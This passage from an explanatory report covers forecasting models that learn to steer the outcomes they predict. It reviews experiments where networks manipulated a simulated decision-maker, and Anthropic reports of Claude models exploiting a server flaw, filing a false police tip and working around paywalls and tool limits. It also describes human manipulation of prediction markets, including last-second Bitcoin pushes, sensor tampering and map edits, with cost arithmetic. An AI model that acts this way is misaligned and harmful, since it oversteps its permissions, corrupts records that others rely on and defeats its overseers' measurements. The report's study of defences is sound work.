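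Krueger and colleagues reduced these two problems with a method they call context swapping. They moved every learner to a different copy of the environment at each step, so that another learner received the benefit of any investment. Failures fell almost to the level of ordinary training, though agents in populations of ten still cooperated up to 20% of the time when the software compared them after every step. A company could do something similar by giving each new question about the same bank to a different forecaster. A forecaster would then no longer benefit from making the bank's future easier to predict, but it could still benefit from changing the event it is currently predicting.

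The researchers also simulated a news website with ten types of reader and ten types of article. A small neural network predicted which article each reader would click and put that article at the top of the page. Seeing an article increased a reader's interest in its topic, and readers who disliked the top article became less likely to return. The network could therefore raise its accuracy by making readers more predictable or driving some away.

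Over 20 trials, population-based training raised accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also changed readers' interests more and the mix of readers faster. Typically, only one type of reader was left after a few hundred steps. Some of this would have happened under any training method, because the simulation itself makes readers change. Population-based training changed readers more than ordinary training only among learners with an accuracy above 60%, and weaker learners changed their readers less. Context swapping didn't help on the simulated website, perhaps because the copies of the site grew too different.

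None of these learners was a language model, and the researchers designed the problems to make influence easy to learn. The results still matter for forecasting because companies already select between models. Suppose a company runs many live forecasters, and 1% of them have a habit that makes their events more predictable, such as wording alarming forecasts in a way that prompts readers to act. Every month, the company replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. If a forecaster with the habit has a 40% chance of being in the best fifth and a 10% chance of being in the worst, the share with the habit grows by about 30% a month and reaches about 5% in six months, even if nobody at the company knows the habit exists. Hudson notes that economic competition can have the same effect, as when customers move to whichever forecaster has the best record.

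### Training with and without a rival

In the experiments in *Joint Scoring Rules*, training does act on the incentive. Hudson trained small networks to advise a simulated decision-maker with randomly generated preferences and eight possible actions. For each action, the network forecast the probabilities of eight outcomes. The decision-maker tended to take the action whose forecast outcomes it preferred, and the network received a log score for its forecast about that action.

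Hudson deliberately changed ordinary training in one way, by including each forecast's effect on the decision when calculating how to adjust the network. This directly trained the network towards steering the decision-maker, which backtests do not do.

Some networks trained without a rival, on their own score. Others trained on the difference between their score and a rival's, which makes the competition zero-sum. The rival was either a frozen copy that made identical forecasts or a slightly different version of the same network, which Hudson created by randomly switching off parts of the network. The table describes Hudson's plots of the results over the course of training.

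| Training | Accuracy for the chosen action | Accuracy for all eight actions | Benefit to the decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own score only | Rose the most | Rose at first, then fell sharply | Levelled off early, at a lower level |
| Zero-sum, either rival | Rose | Rose | Kept rising |

The gap between the two kinds of accuracy shows the manipulation. Networks trained alone gave misleading forecasts about the less predictable actions, which steered the decision-maker towards outcomes that were easy to forecast. The problem grew as training went on. The worse a network's forecast for an action was, the more its score improved when it steered the decision-maker away from that action, so training never corrected the forecast. The manipulative networks looked the best when judged by accuracy for the chosen action, which is all that a developer could measure in real life.

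The frozen copy prevents this because steering the decision-maker changes both scores equally, so only a more accurate forecast raises the network's reward.

Hudson also retrained networks that had already learned to manipulate. Training against a frozen copy had about the same effect as removing the push towards steering, which Hudson compares to training only on historical data. Training against the slightly different rival reduced manipulation faster and further, perhaps because the decision-maker then tried a wider range of actions. The main results didn't change much when Hudson used the Brier score, averaged the forecasters' reports, added more rivals or trained the networks on historical data first. The last of these results suggests that training a model on historical data first would not stop it from learning to manipulate if its developers later trained it in a way that rewarded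 influence.

These networks could influence events only through their forecasts. The experiments don't test whether competition restrains a forecaster that can also send emails or trade. In theory, competition could make such a forecaster more dangerous.

### Evidence from language models

No published experiment appears to have shown that a language model rewarded for its forecasts acted to make them come true. FutureWorld had some of the necessary conditions, since its models searched the live web and learned from the next day's outcomes. But Han and colleagues measured forecast quality, not whether the models affected anything, and small models with a search tool had little chance of affecting outcomes such as the temperature in Dallas.

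Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty by putting a model in a simulated office, asking it whether certain meetings would go ahead, and giving it an email account it could use to cancel them. They could train one copy on recorded outcomes and another on outcomes that respond to its emails, then count the meetings each one cancels. A third group, trained only by selecting the best scorers, would show whether the results of Krueger and colleagues hold for language models.

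The closest evidence so far comes from models that took unintended actions on the internet while doing other tasks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action by its Claude models: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, working around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around the limits of a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact.

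In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police website, it used a form to say that it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them in October. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam. Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given.

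None of the four categories concerns forecasting, and persistence is not the same as trying to control an outcome. A persistent forecaster would be more likely to get past a paywall in search of the answer than to cause the event. That would harm the website's owner, but it would improve the forecast without changing what happened. Readers also can't tell from the report how common such behaviour is, because Anthropic gave neither the number of incidents nor the share of test runs in which they occurred (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*).

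The cases do undermine one reason to think live training is safe, which is that a model will use its tools only as its developers intended. Training can reinforce only actions that a model tries, and these models tried some that nobody had asked for. Suppose a live forecaster had sent the false tip while predicting whether the police would announce an arrest. If an arrest followed and the forecast scored well, the training update would have made such tips more likely, even if the tip had nothing to do with the arrest. Over many questions, training would on average reinforce only the actions that helped make the forecasts come true.

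Anthropic has suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring software reliably catches this behaviour. It is also changing its training to make the behaviour less likely. Rijo reports that Anthropic's review of past cases now includes reinforcement learning environments in which Claude has internet access, the setting most similar to training a forecaster live.

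### Forecasters that can only read

One proposed safeguard is to let a forecaster read but not act. In the strictest version, the model receives documents that someone else has collected, has no tools, and produces only a probability. It can't send emails, trade or fill in forms, so training can't reward it for doing so. This may reduce accuracy only slightly if another system does the research well, as in Mantic's project. But the restriction has to cover the whole pipeline, because a research model that had a browser and shared the forecaster's reward could still influence outcomes.

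A looser version lets the forecaster browse the web with a tool that only fetches pages. This is less secure because every fetch sends a request to someone else's computer, and a badly designed website may change its records in response. In Anthropic's cases, some of its models used link-shortening services to get around the limits of such a tool, and the operator of one service contacted the company about it. Letting the forecaster search a stored copy of the web, updated each day, would avoid these requests and still give it recent news.

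In both versions, the probability itself can still influence people, as in the bank-run example. A read-only model that searched for the forecast with the best expected score could choose a number because of its effect on the outcome. A company that kept only its best-scoring forecasters could unknowingly select for the same behaviour. Limiting the output to a number also leaves out the reasons for the forecast, which people usually want when deciding whether to act on it.

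An operator could measure this influence by publishing a random selection of forecasts and withholding the rest. Suppose events that the forecaster puts at 20% happen 20% of the time when nobody sees the forecast, but only 15% of the time when people do. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 900 independent questions in each group. This is feasible for a service that answers thousands of routine questions, but not for one that advises on a few wars or bank failures. The difference wouldn't show whether the forecaster had sought the influence or people had heeded a good warning.

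The safeguard also lasts only as long as people keep the model away from tools. If a bank connects a read-only forecaster to its trading software, the model gains a way to influence the events it predicts, and its earlier training will not have tested how it uses that power.

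## How people have manipulated outcomes in prediction markets

Some traders in prediction markets can influence the events they bet on. A contract bought for 10 cents pays $1 if the event happens, so a trader who can make it happen has an incentive to do so. A scored forecaster who can influence the outcome has the same incentive, but the trader's gain grows with the size of the bet.

News reports often use "manipulation" and "insider trading" to describe quite different kinds of conduct. Macey and Enriques (2026), in *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*, treat insider trading, manipulation and contracts prone to corruption as separate problems. When training models on market questions, it helps to separate five kinds of conduct by how they affect the recorded outcome.

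| What the trader does | Example | Effect on the recorded outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the event | Buys Bitcoin to push its price over a line | True, but the trader caused it |
| Changes the measurement | Heats a thermometer | False |
| Changes the ruling | Alters the map that decides a bet | False |
| Moves the market price | Buys contracts to make a candidate look stronger | None, unless people react to the price |
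| Trades on inside knowledge | Bets on a secret military operation | None |

### Changing the event

On 12 February 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price is at least as high at the end of a five-minute window as at the start. In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) examined 16,073 of these windows up to 8 April. They suspected that some traders were betting on the contract and then buying or selling Bitcoin itself just before the window closed.

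After the launch, the net flow of orders on Binance, the largest Bitcoin exchange, was about 50% higher in the last ten seconds of a window than in the months before any such contract existed. The increase was about 3.9 times as large in windows that the market still rated close to even, where a small push could decide the result. In those windows, about a quarter of the final price movement reversed within ten seconds, whereas a price that moves on real news should stay at its new level.

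Dai and colleagues then selected the 10% of windows with the largest final burst of trading relative to the rest of the window. The table shows how often the less likely side won in these windows when the burst went against the favourite.

| Market's probability for the favourite | Underdog won, ordinary windows | Underdog won, large push against the favourite |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 41% | 65% |
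| 60–70% | 29% | 68% |
| 70–80% | 18% | 54% |
| 80–90% | 9% | 54% |
| 90–100% | 1% | 34% |

A large trade moves the price whatever the trader's motive, so the table alone doesn't prove intent. The main innocent explanation is hedging: a dealer who has sold many contracts buys Bitcoin to offset the risk. But when one side is almost certain to win, the dealer has almost nothing to hedge, and dealers would normally build up a hedge over the window, not in the last ten seconds.

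The study has weaker evidence about who manipulated the markets, and how much they made, than about the overturned results. It labels 821 wallets as manipulators because each traded in at least five of the suspicious windows and made at least $2,000 in them. Together these wallets made $8.2 million in those windows, where ordinary traders lost $7.6 million, and roughly broke even elsewhere. But the study selected the wallets partly by profit, so some may only have been lucky, and lucky wallets would also break even elsewhere.

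Election candidates can also influence the events that people bet on. On 22 April 2026, the prediction market Kalshi announced that it had fined three congressional candidates and suspended them for five years for betting on their own races. *Kalshi fines and suspends 3 congressional candidates* (Bedayn and Riddle, 2026) reports that Matt Klein of Minnesota bet $50 out of curiosity and apologized. Mark Moran of Virginia said the bets were meant to draw attention to such markets' influence on elections. Ezekiel Enriquez of Texas bet less than $100 and lost the primary with under 2% of the vote.

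Nothing suggests that any of the three changed a campaign to win a bet. A candidate can always lose on purpose or withdraw, though it isn't easy to arrange a win, as Enriquez's result shows. Lowenstein Sandler's *CFTC and Kalshi Announce Enforcement Actions Targeting Prediction Markets* reports that Moran traded in a market on who would run for public office that year. That outcome is even easier to control, because a person can settle it by entering a race.

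### Changing the measurement or the ruling

In April 2026, Polymarket ran daily contracts on the temperature in Paris, settled using readings from a single automated station at Charles de Gaulle airport. On two days that month, traders won bets on unexpected spikes. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim) reports that France's weather service, Météo-France, filed a police complaint for tampering. Its technicians had first examined the data and inspected the station, according to *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (Insurance Journal, 2026), which also reports that betting on each of those days was more than double the usual volume.

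The complaint shows that the weather service suspected tampering, but it doesn't show who did it or how. Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) lists a hair dryer, a lighter and a lucky coincidence as possible explanations. *France Probes Suspected Tampering of Paris Airport Weather Sensor*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, repeats an estimate by the blockchain firm Bubblemaps that the trader behind one wallet turned about $120 into $21,000 on the second spike.

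Even when every instrument works, a bet can be settled wrongly if someone alters the source used to settle it. Polymarket settled some bets on the war in Ukraine with a map from the Institute for the Study of War, a think tank in Washington. In November 2025, the map briefly showed a Russian advance in Myrnohrad. The institute's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) confirms that someone made an "unauthorized and unapproved edit", which the institute removed before the next day's work began.

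404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reports that the bet had already resolved yes by then. NV's *Unauthorized edit to Ukraine frontline map triggers massive betting payout* reports more than $1.3 million in trading volume and returns as high as 33,000%. To earn that return, a trader would have had to buy at about 0.3 cents per $1 payout, a price that implied the advance had almost no chance of happening.

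The false edit certainly happened, but the motive is inferred from its timing. The institute's statement doesn't mention betting, and the published times for the edit don't quite match. 404 Media places it just before 10:48 UTC on 15 November, while the institute places it during the following night, US Eastern time. NV cites later reports that the institute fired the staff member it believed responsible.

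### Moving the price and trading on knowledge

A trader can also buy contracts just to make an event look more likely. Earlier research, reviewed by Dai and colleagues, mostly suggested that this has little lasting effect. In theory, a distorted price attracts better-informed traders, who profit by correcting it. Laboratory traders learned to discount manipulators' bids, and past attempts in real markets had only brief effects. But in a field experiment, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) placed trades at random in hundreds of markets and found that the effects faded but were still visible 60 days later.

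Moving a market's price can change the outcome only if people respond to the price. In NPR's *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases* (2026), the economist Rajiv Sethi warns that election markets can be self-fulfilling, because a candidate who seems to be losing momentum may lose support. A false price could therefore change the election result.

Trading on inside knowledge is a different case, because it usually makes the price more accurate. In April 2026, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American prediction markets, accused a soldier, Gannon Ken Van Dyke, of using classified information to bet on the removal of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Lowenstein Sandler reports that he allegedly made more than $404,000 and was also indicted in a parallel criminal case. He is accused of betting on what he knew as one of the operation's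 planners, not of trying to change the operation to win a bet.

A well-timed bet may not involve inside knowledge. On 6 November 2026, the New York Times reported that researchers at Vanderbilt University had flagged large winning bets on the Senate races in Nebraska and Michigan. The trader had placed them before the release of polls that favoured the same candidates, including a Times/Siena survey, and was suspected of having seen the results early.

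Two days later, Abrams (2026) offered other explanations in *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory*. The trader had a long history of large, risky trades and had bet on Michigan while the Times/Siena interviews were still under way. The same person may also have bet $153,000 on Nebraska ten minutes after that state's poll came out. Someone with an advance copy of a poll could have sold at a profit as soon as it moved the market, but this trader held until election day. Two experts who reviewed the analysis said the evidence did not strongly suggest foul play. Even a trader who had seen the polls early would have had no more influence over the election result than any other voter.

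### Which questions are easy to manipulate

The five-minute contract shows how the gain from manipulation compares with its cost. Suppose a trader pays $1,000 for 10,000 contracts on an underdog at 10 cents each, then buys $1 million of Bitcoin in the last ten seconds and loses 0.1%, or $1,000, to fees and price changes in buying and reselling it. In the table, the costs are assumptions, and the chances of winning come from the study, including its results after August 2026, when Polymarket began settling on the average price over the last 60 seconds.

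| | No push | Push, settled on one price | Push, settled on a 60-second average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 1% | 34.2% | 2.5% |
| Expected payout | $100 | $3,420 | $250 |
| Cost of contracts | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Cost of push | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Expected result | −$900 | +$1,420 | −$1,750 |

The cost of the push doesn't depend on how many contracts the trader holds. If the contracts settle on one price, the trader breaks even at about 4,100 contracts, which cost $410. About 105,000 contracts changed hands in a typical window, so a trader could probably have bought that many. The incentive to manipulate an outcome therefore grows with the amount of money bet on it, even if the event stays just as hard to change.

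A short settlement period also makes manipulation easier, because the trader has to control the outcome only briefly. The Paris contracts each covered a whole day but had the same weakness, because they settled on the day's highest temperature. According to Particle.news, the spikes of 4–5°C were brief but set that high. A reading 4.5°C too high for ten minutes can decide such a bet, but would raise the day's average by only 0.03°C.

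Relying on one source also makes a question easier to manipulate. If a question about whether an army has captured a road junction is resolved using a single map, one person with access to the map can change the answer by altering it. Some of these changes need only a computer, so AI agents that can act on real websites are closer to being able to make them. Elections and wars are much harder to manipulate directly, but people can still exploit weaknesses in how their outcomes are measured or ruled on.

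### Which defences work

The best evidence for any defence comes from Polymarket's change to the Bitcoin contract. Dai and colleagues first published their findings on 30 June 2026, and Bloomberg reported them two weeks later. Polymarket introduced a 30-second average for the five-minute contract on 7 August and lengthened it to 60 seconds a week later. With the 60-second average, a push in the last ten seconds moved the settlement price a sixth as much as it had before.

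The researchers compared the 79 days before the change with 79 days under the 60-second rule. Before the change, a large push against a favourite rated at 90% or more succeeded 27% of the time, compared with 0.7% in ordinary windows. Under the new rule, such pushes succeeded 2.5% of the time, compared with 2.0% in ordinary windows. Bad publicity can't explain why the remaining pushes stopped working, though it might have made pushes less common. The researchers also found little sign that traders had adapted by spreading their pushes over the full minute.

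Profits also fell. The 921 wallets that the study labelled manipulators before the change made $7.4 million in suspicious windows during those 79 days and $8,000 in such windows afterwards. Some decline was likely anyway, because the researchers had chosen these wallets for their earlier profits.

Longer contracts also seem harder to manipulate. When Polymarket's 15-minute Bitcoin contract settled, late order flow rose by only 7%, and the price did not reverse afterwards. Dai and colleagues explain this with a model in which informed traders gradually move the price away from the line that separates winning from losing. A manipulator's push can change the outcome only if the price is still near that line at the end. In their model, if informed traders place 40% of the orders, a push could decide 42% of contracts after two rounds of trading, 10% after ten and 3% after 20.

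Using several sources works only if they are hard to change together. The Bitcoin contract already combined prices from many exchanges, but traders who profit from price differences keep those prices close together, so moving the price on one exchange can move it on all of them. Weather stations don't have this problem, because warming the air at one airport doesn't change the temperature reading in the next town. A market that depends on a map could wait for the final version. The Institute for the Study of War now adds a note to its map while edits are under way and another when they are finished.

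Bans on participants are harder to assess. Kalshi prohibits trading by anyone with "any influence, directly or indirectly" on an event. Both Kalshi and Polymarket's US exchange published new rules in March 2026. Venable's *Kalshi and Polymarket Move to Curb Insider Trading Amid Regulatory Scrutiny* (2026) links these rules to expected legislation. The fines that followed ranged from about $540 to $6,229. Klein's fine was nearly 11 times the $50 bet. A fine that size might deter a curious candidate but not someone expecting to make $400,000.

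Kalshi also checks its users' names against those of campaign staff in federal election records. WHYY's *Campaign staffers keep trying to bet on races* reports that Kalshi says it blocked dozens of attempted bets this way between May and July. But at least one staffer told NPR they got around the block, and nobody knows how many others did. Enforcing a ban also requires knowing who the traders are, and Polymarket's international site allows anonymous accounts.

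Polymarket relies more on surveillance. A team of 16, led by a former FBI official, receives hundreds of alerts a day about election bets and had investigated dozens of cases by late October 2026. A source told NPR that Polymarket had referred at least two of them to the CFTC. The official says the team has always been able to identify who might be behind the accounts it investigates, but that doesn't show how many manipulators the alerts miss.

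### How common manipulation is

Reported cases can't be used to tell how common manipulation is, because they include only what somebody noticed. The candidates placed small bets that Kalshi could trace to them, and the Paris winnings stood out because the temperature was so unusual. A careful manipulator would choose a less surprising outcome and divide the bet among several accounts. Reports can also make manipulation seem more common than it is, since some suspicious bets, perhaps including those on the Senate races, have ordinary explanations.

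Even the Bitcoin study doesn't measure how often manipulation occurs. It labels 10% of windows as manipulated because the researchers chose to study the top tenth, and some of those probably contain innocent trades. It also covers only one unusually vulnerable contract, so it is weak evidence of how often people tamper with questions about politics or diplomacy.

### Manipulated outcomes as training data

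Developers who train a model on market questions usually treat the market's resolution as the truth. If someone has altered the measurement or ruling behind that resolution, training rewards the wrong forecast.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the Myrnohrad question. Seven study the fighting and forecast 0.3%, while one misreads the evidence and forecasts 20%. With the Brier-based reward and no division by the spread, the mistaken attempt's reward would be 0.035 below the group's average under the correct answer of "no", but 0.31 above it under the false "yes". The false label would therefore reinforce the misreading about nine times as strongly as the correct label would discourage it.

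Like random mistakes in rulings, false labels from manipulation distort forecasts of unlikely events the most. But they aren't random, because manipulators earn the highest returns by making a long shot win. Suppose that underdogs in almost-decided Bitcoin windows win 1% of the time without interference and 34.2% of the time when someone pushes against the favourite. If pushes of this kind occur in 3% of windows, the underdog's overall success rate is

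0.97 × 1% + 0.03 × 34.2% = 2.0%

A model trained on those windows would learn to forecast twice the natural risk. It might also learn to treat a sudden rise in betting as evidence for the less likely outcome. Learning to predict tampering in this way could improve its score on contracts like the Paris ones, but it would not teach the model to predict the weather.

None of the training projects described earlier reports how many of its labels came from manipulated markets. Most used questions about news, so few of their labels are likely to resemble the Bitcoin contracts. Developers can catch some false labels by checking each resolution against later reports from independent sources. This check would probably have exposed the edited map. They can also leave out questions that depend on one instrument or on the price at a single moment.

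Fact-checking won't catch cases in which a trader changed the event itself, because the recorded outcome is true. Bitcoin really did finish above or below the line, if only for a few seconds. A developer would need detailed trading records like those in the Bitcoin study to find these cases. The patterns a model learns from them can also suddenly stop holding. A model trained on windows from before August 2026 would have learned to predict last-second upsets that mostly stopped when Polymarket changed how it calculated the price.
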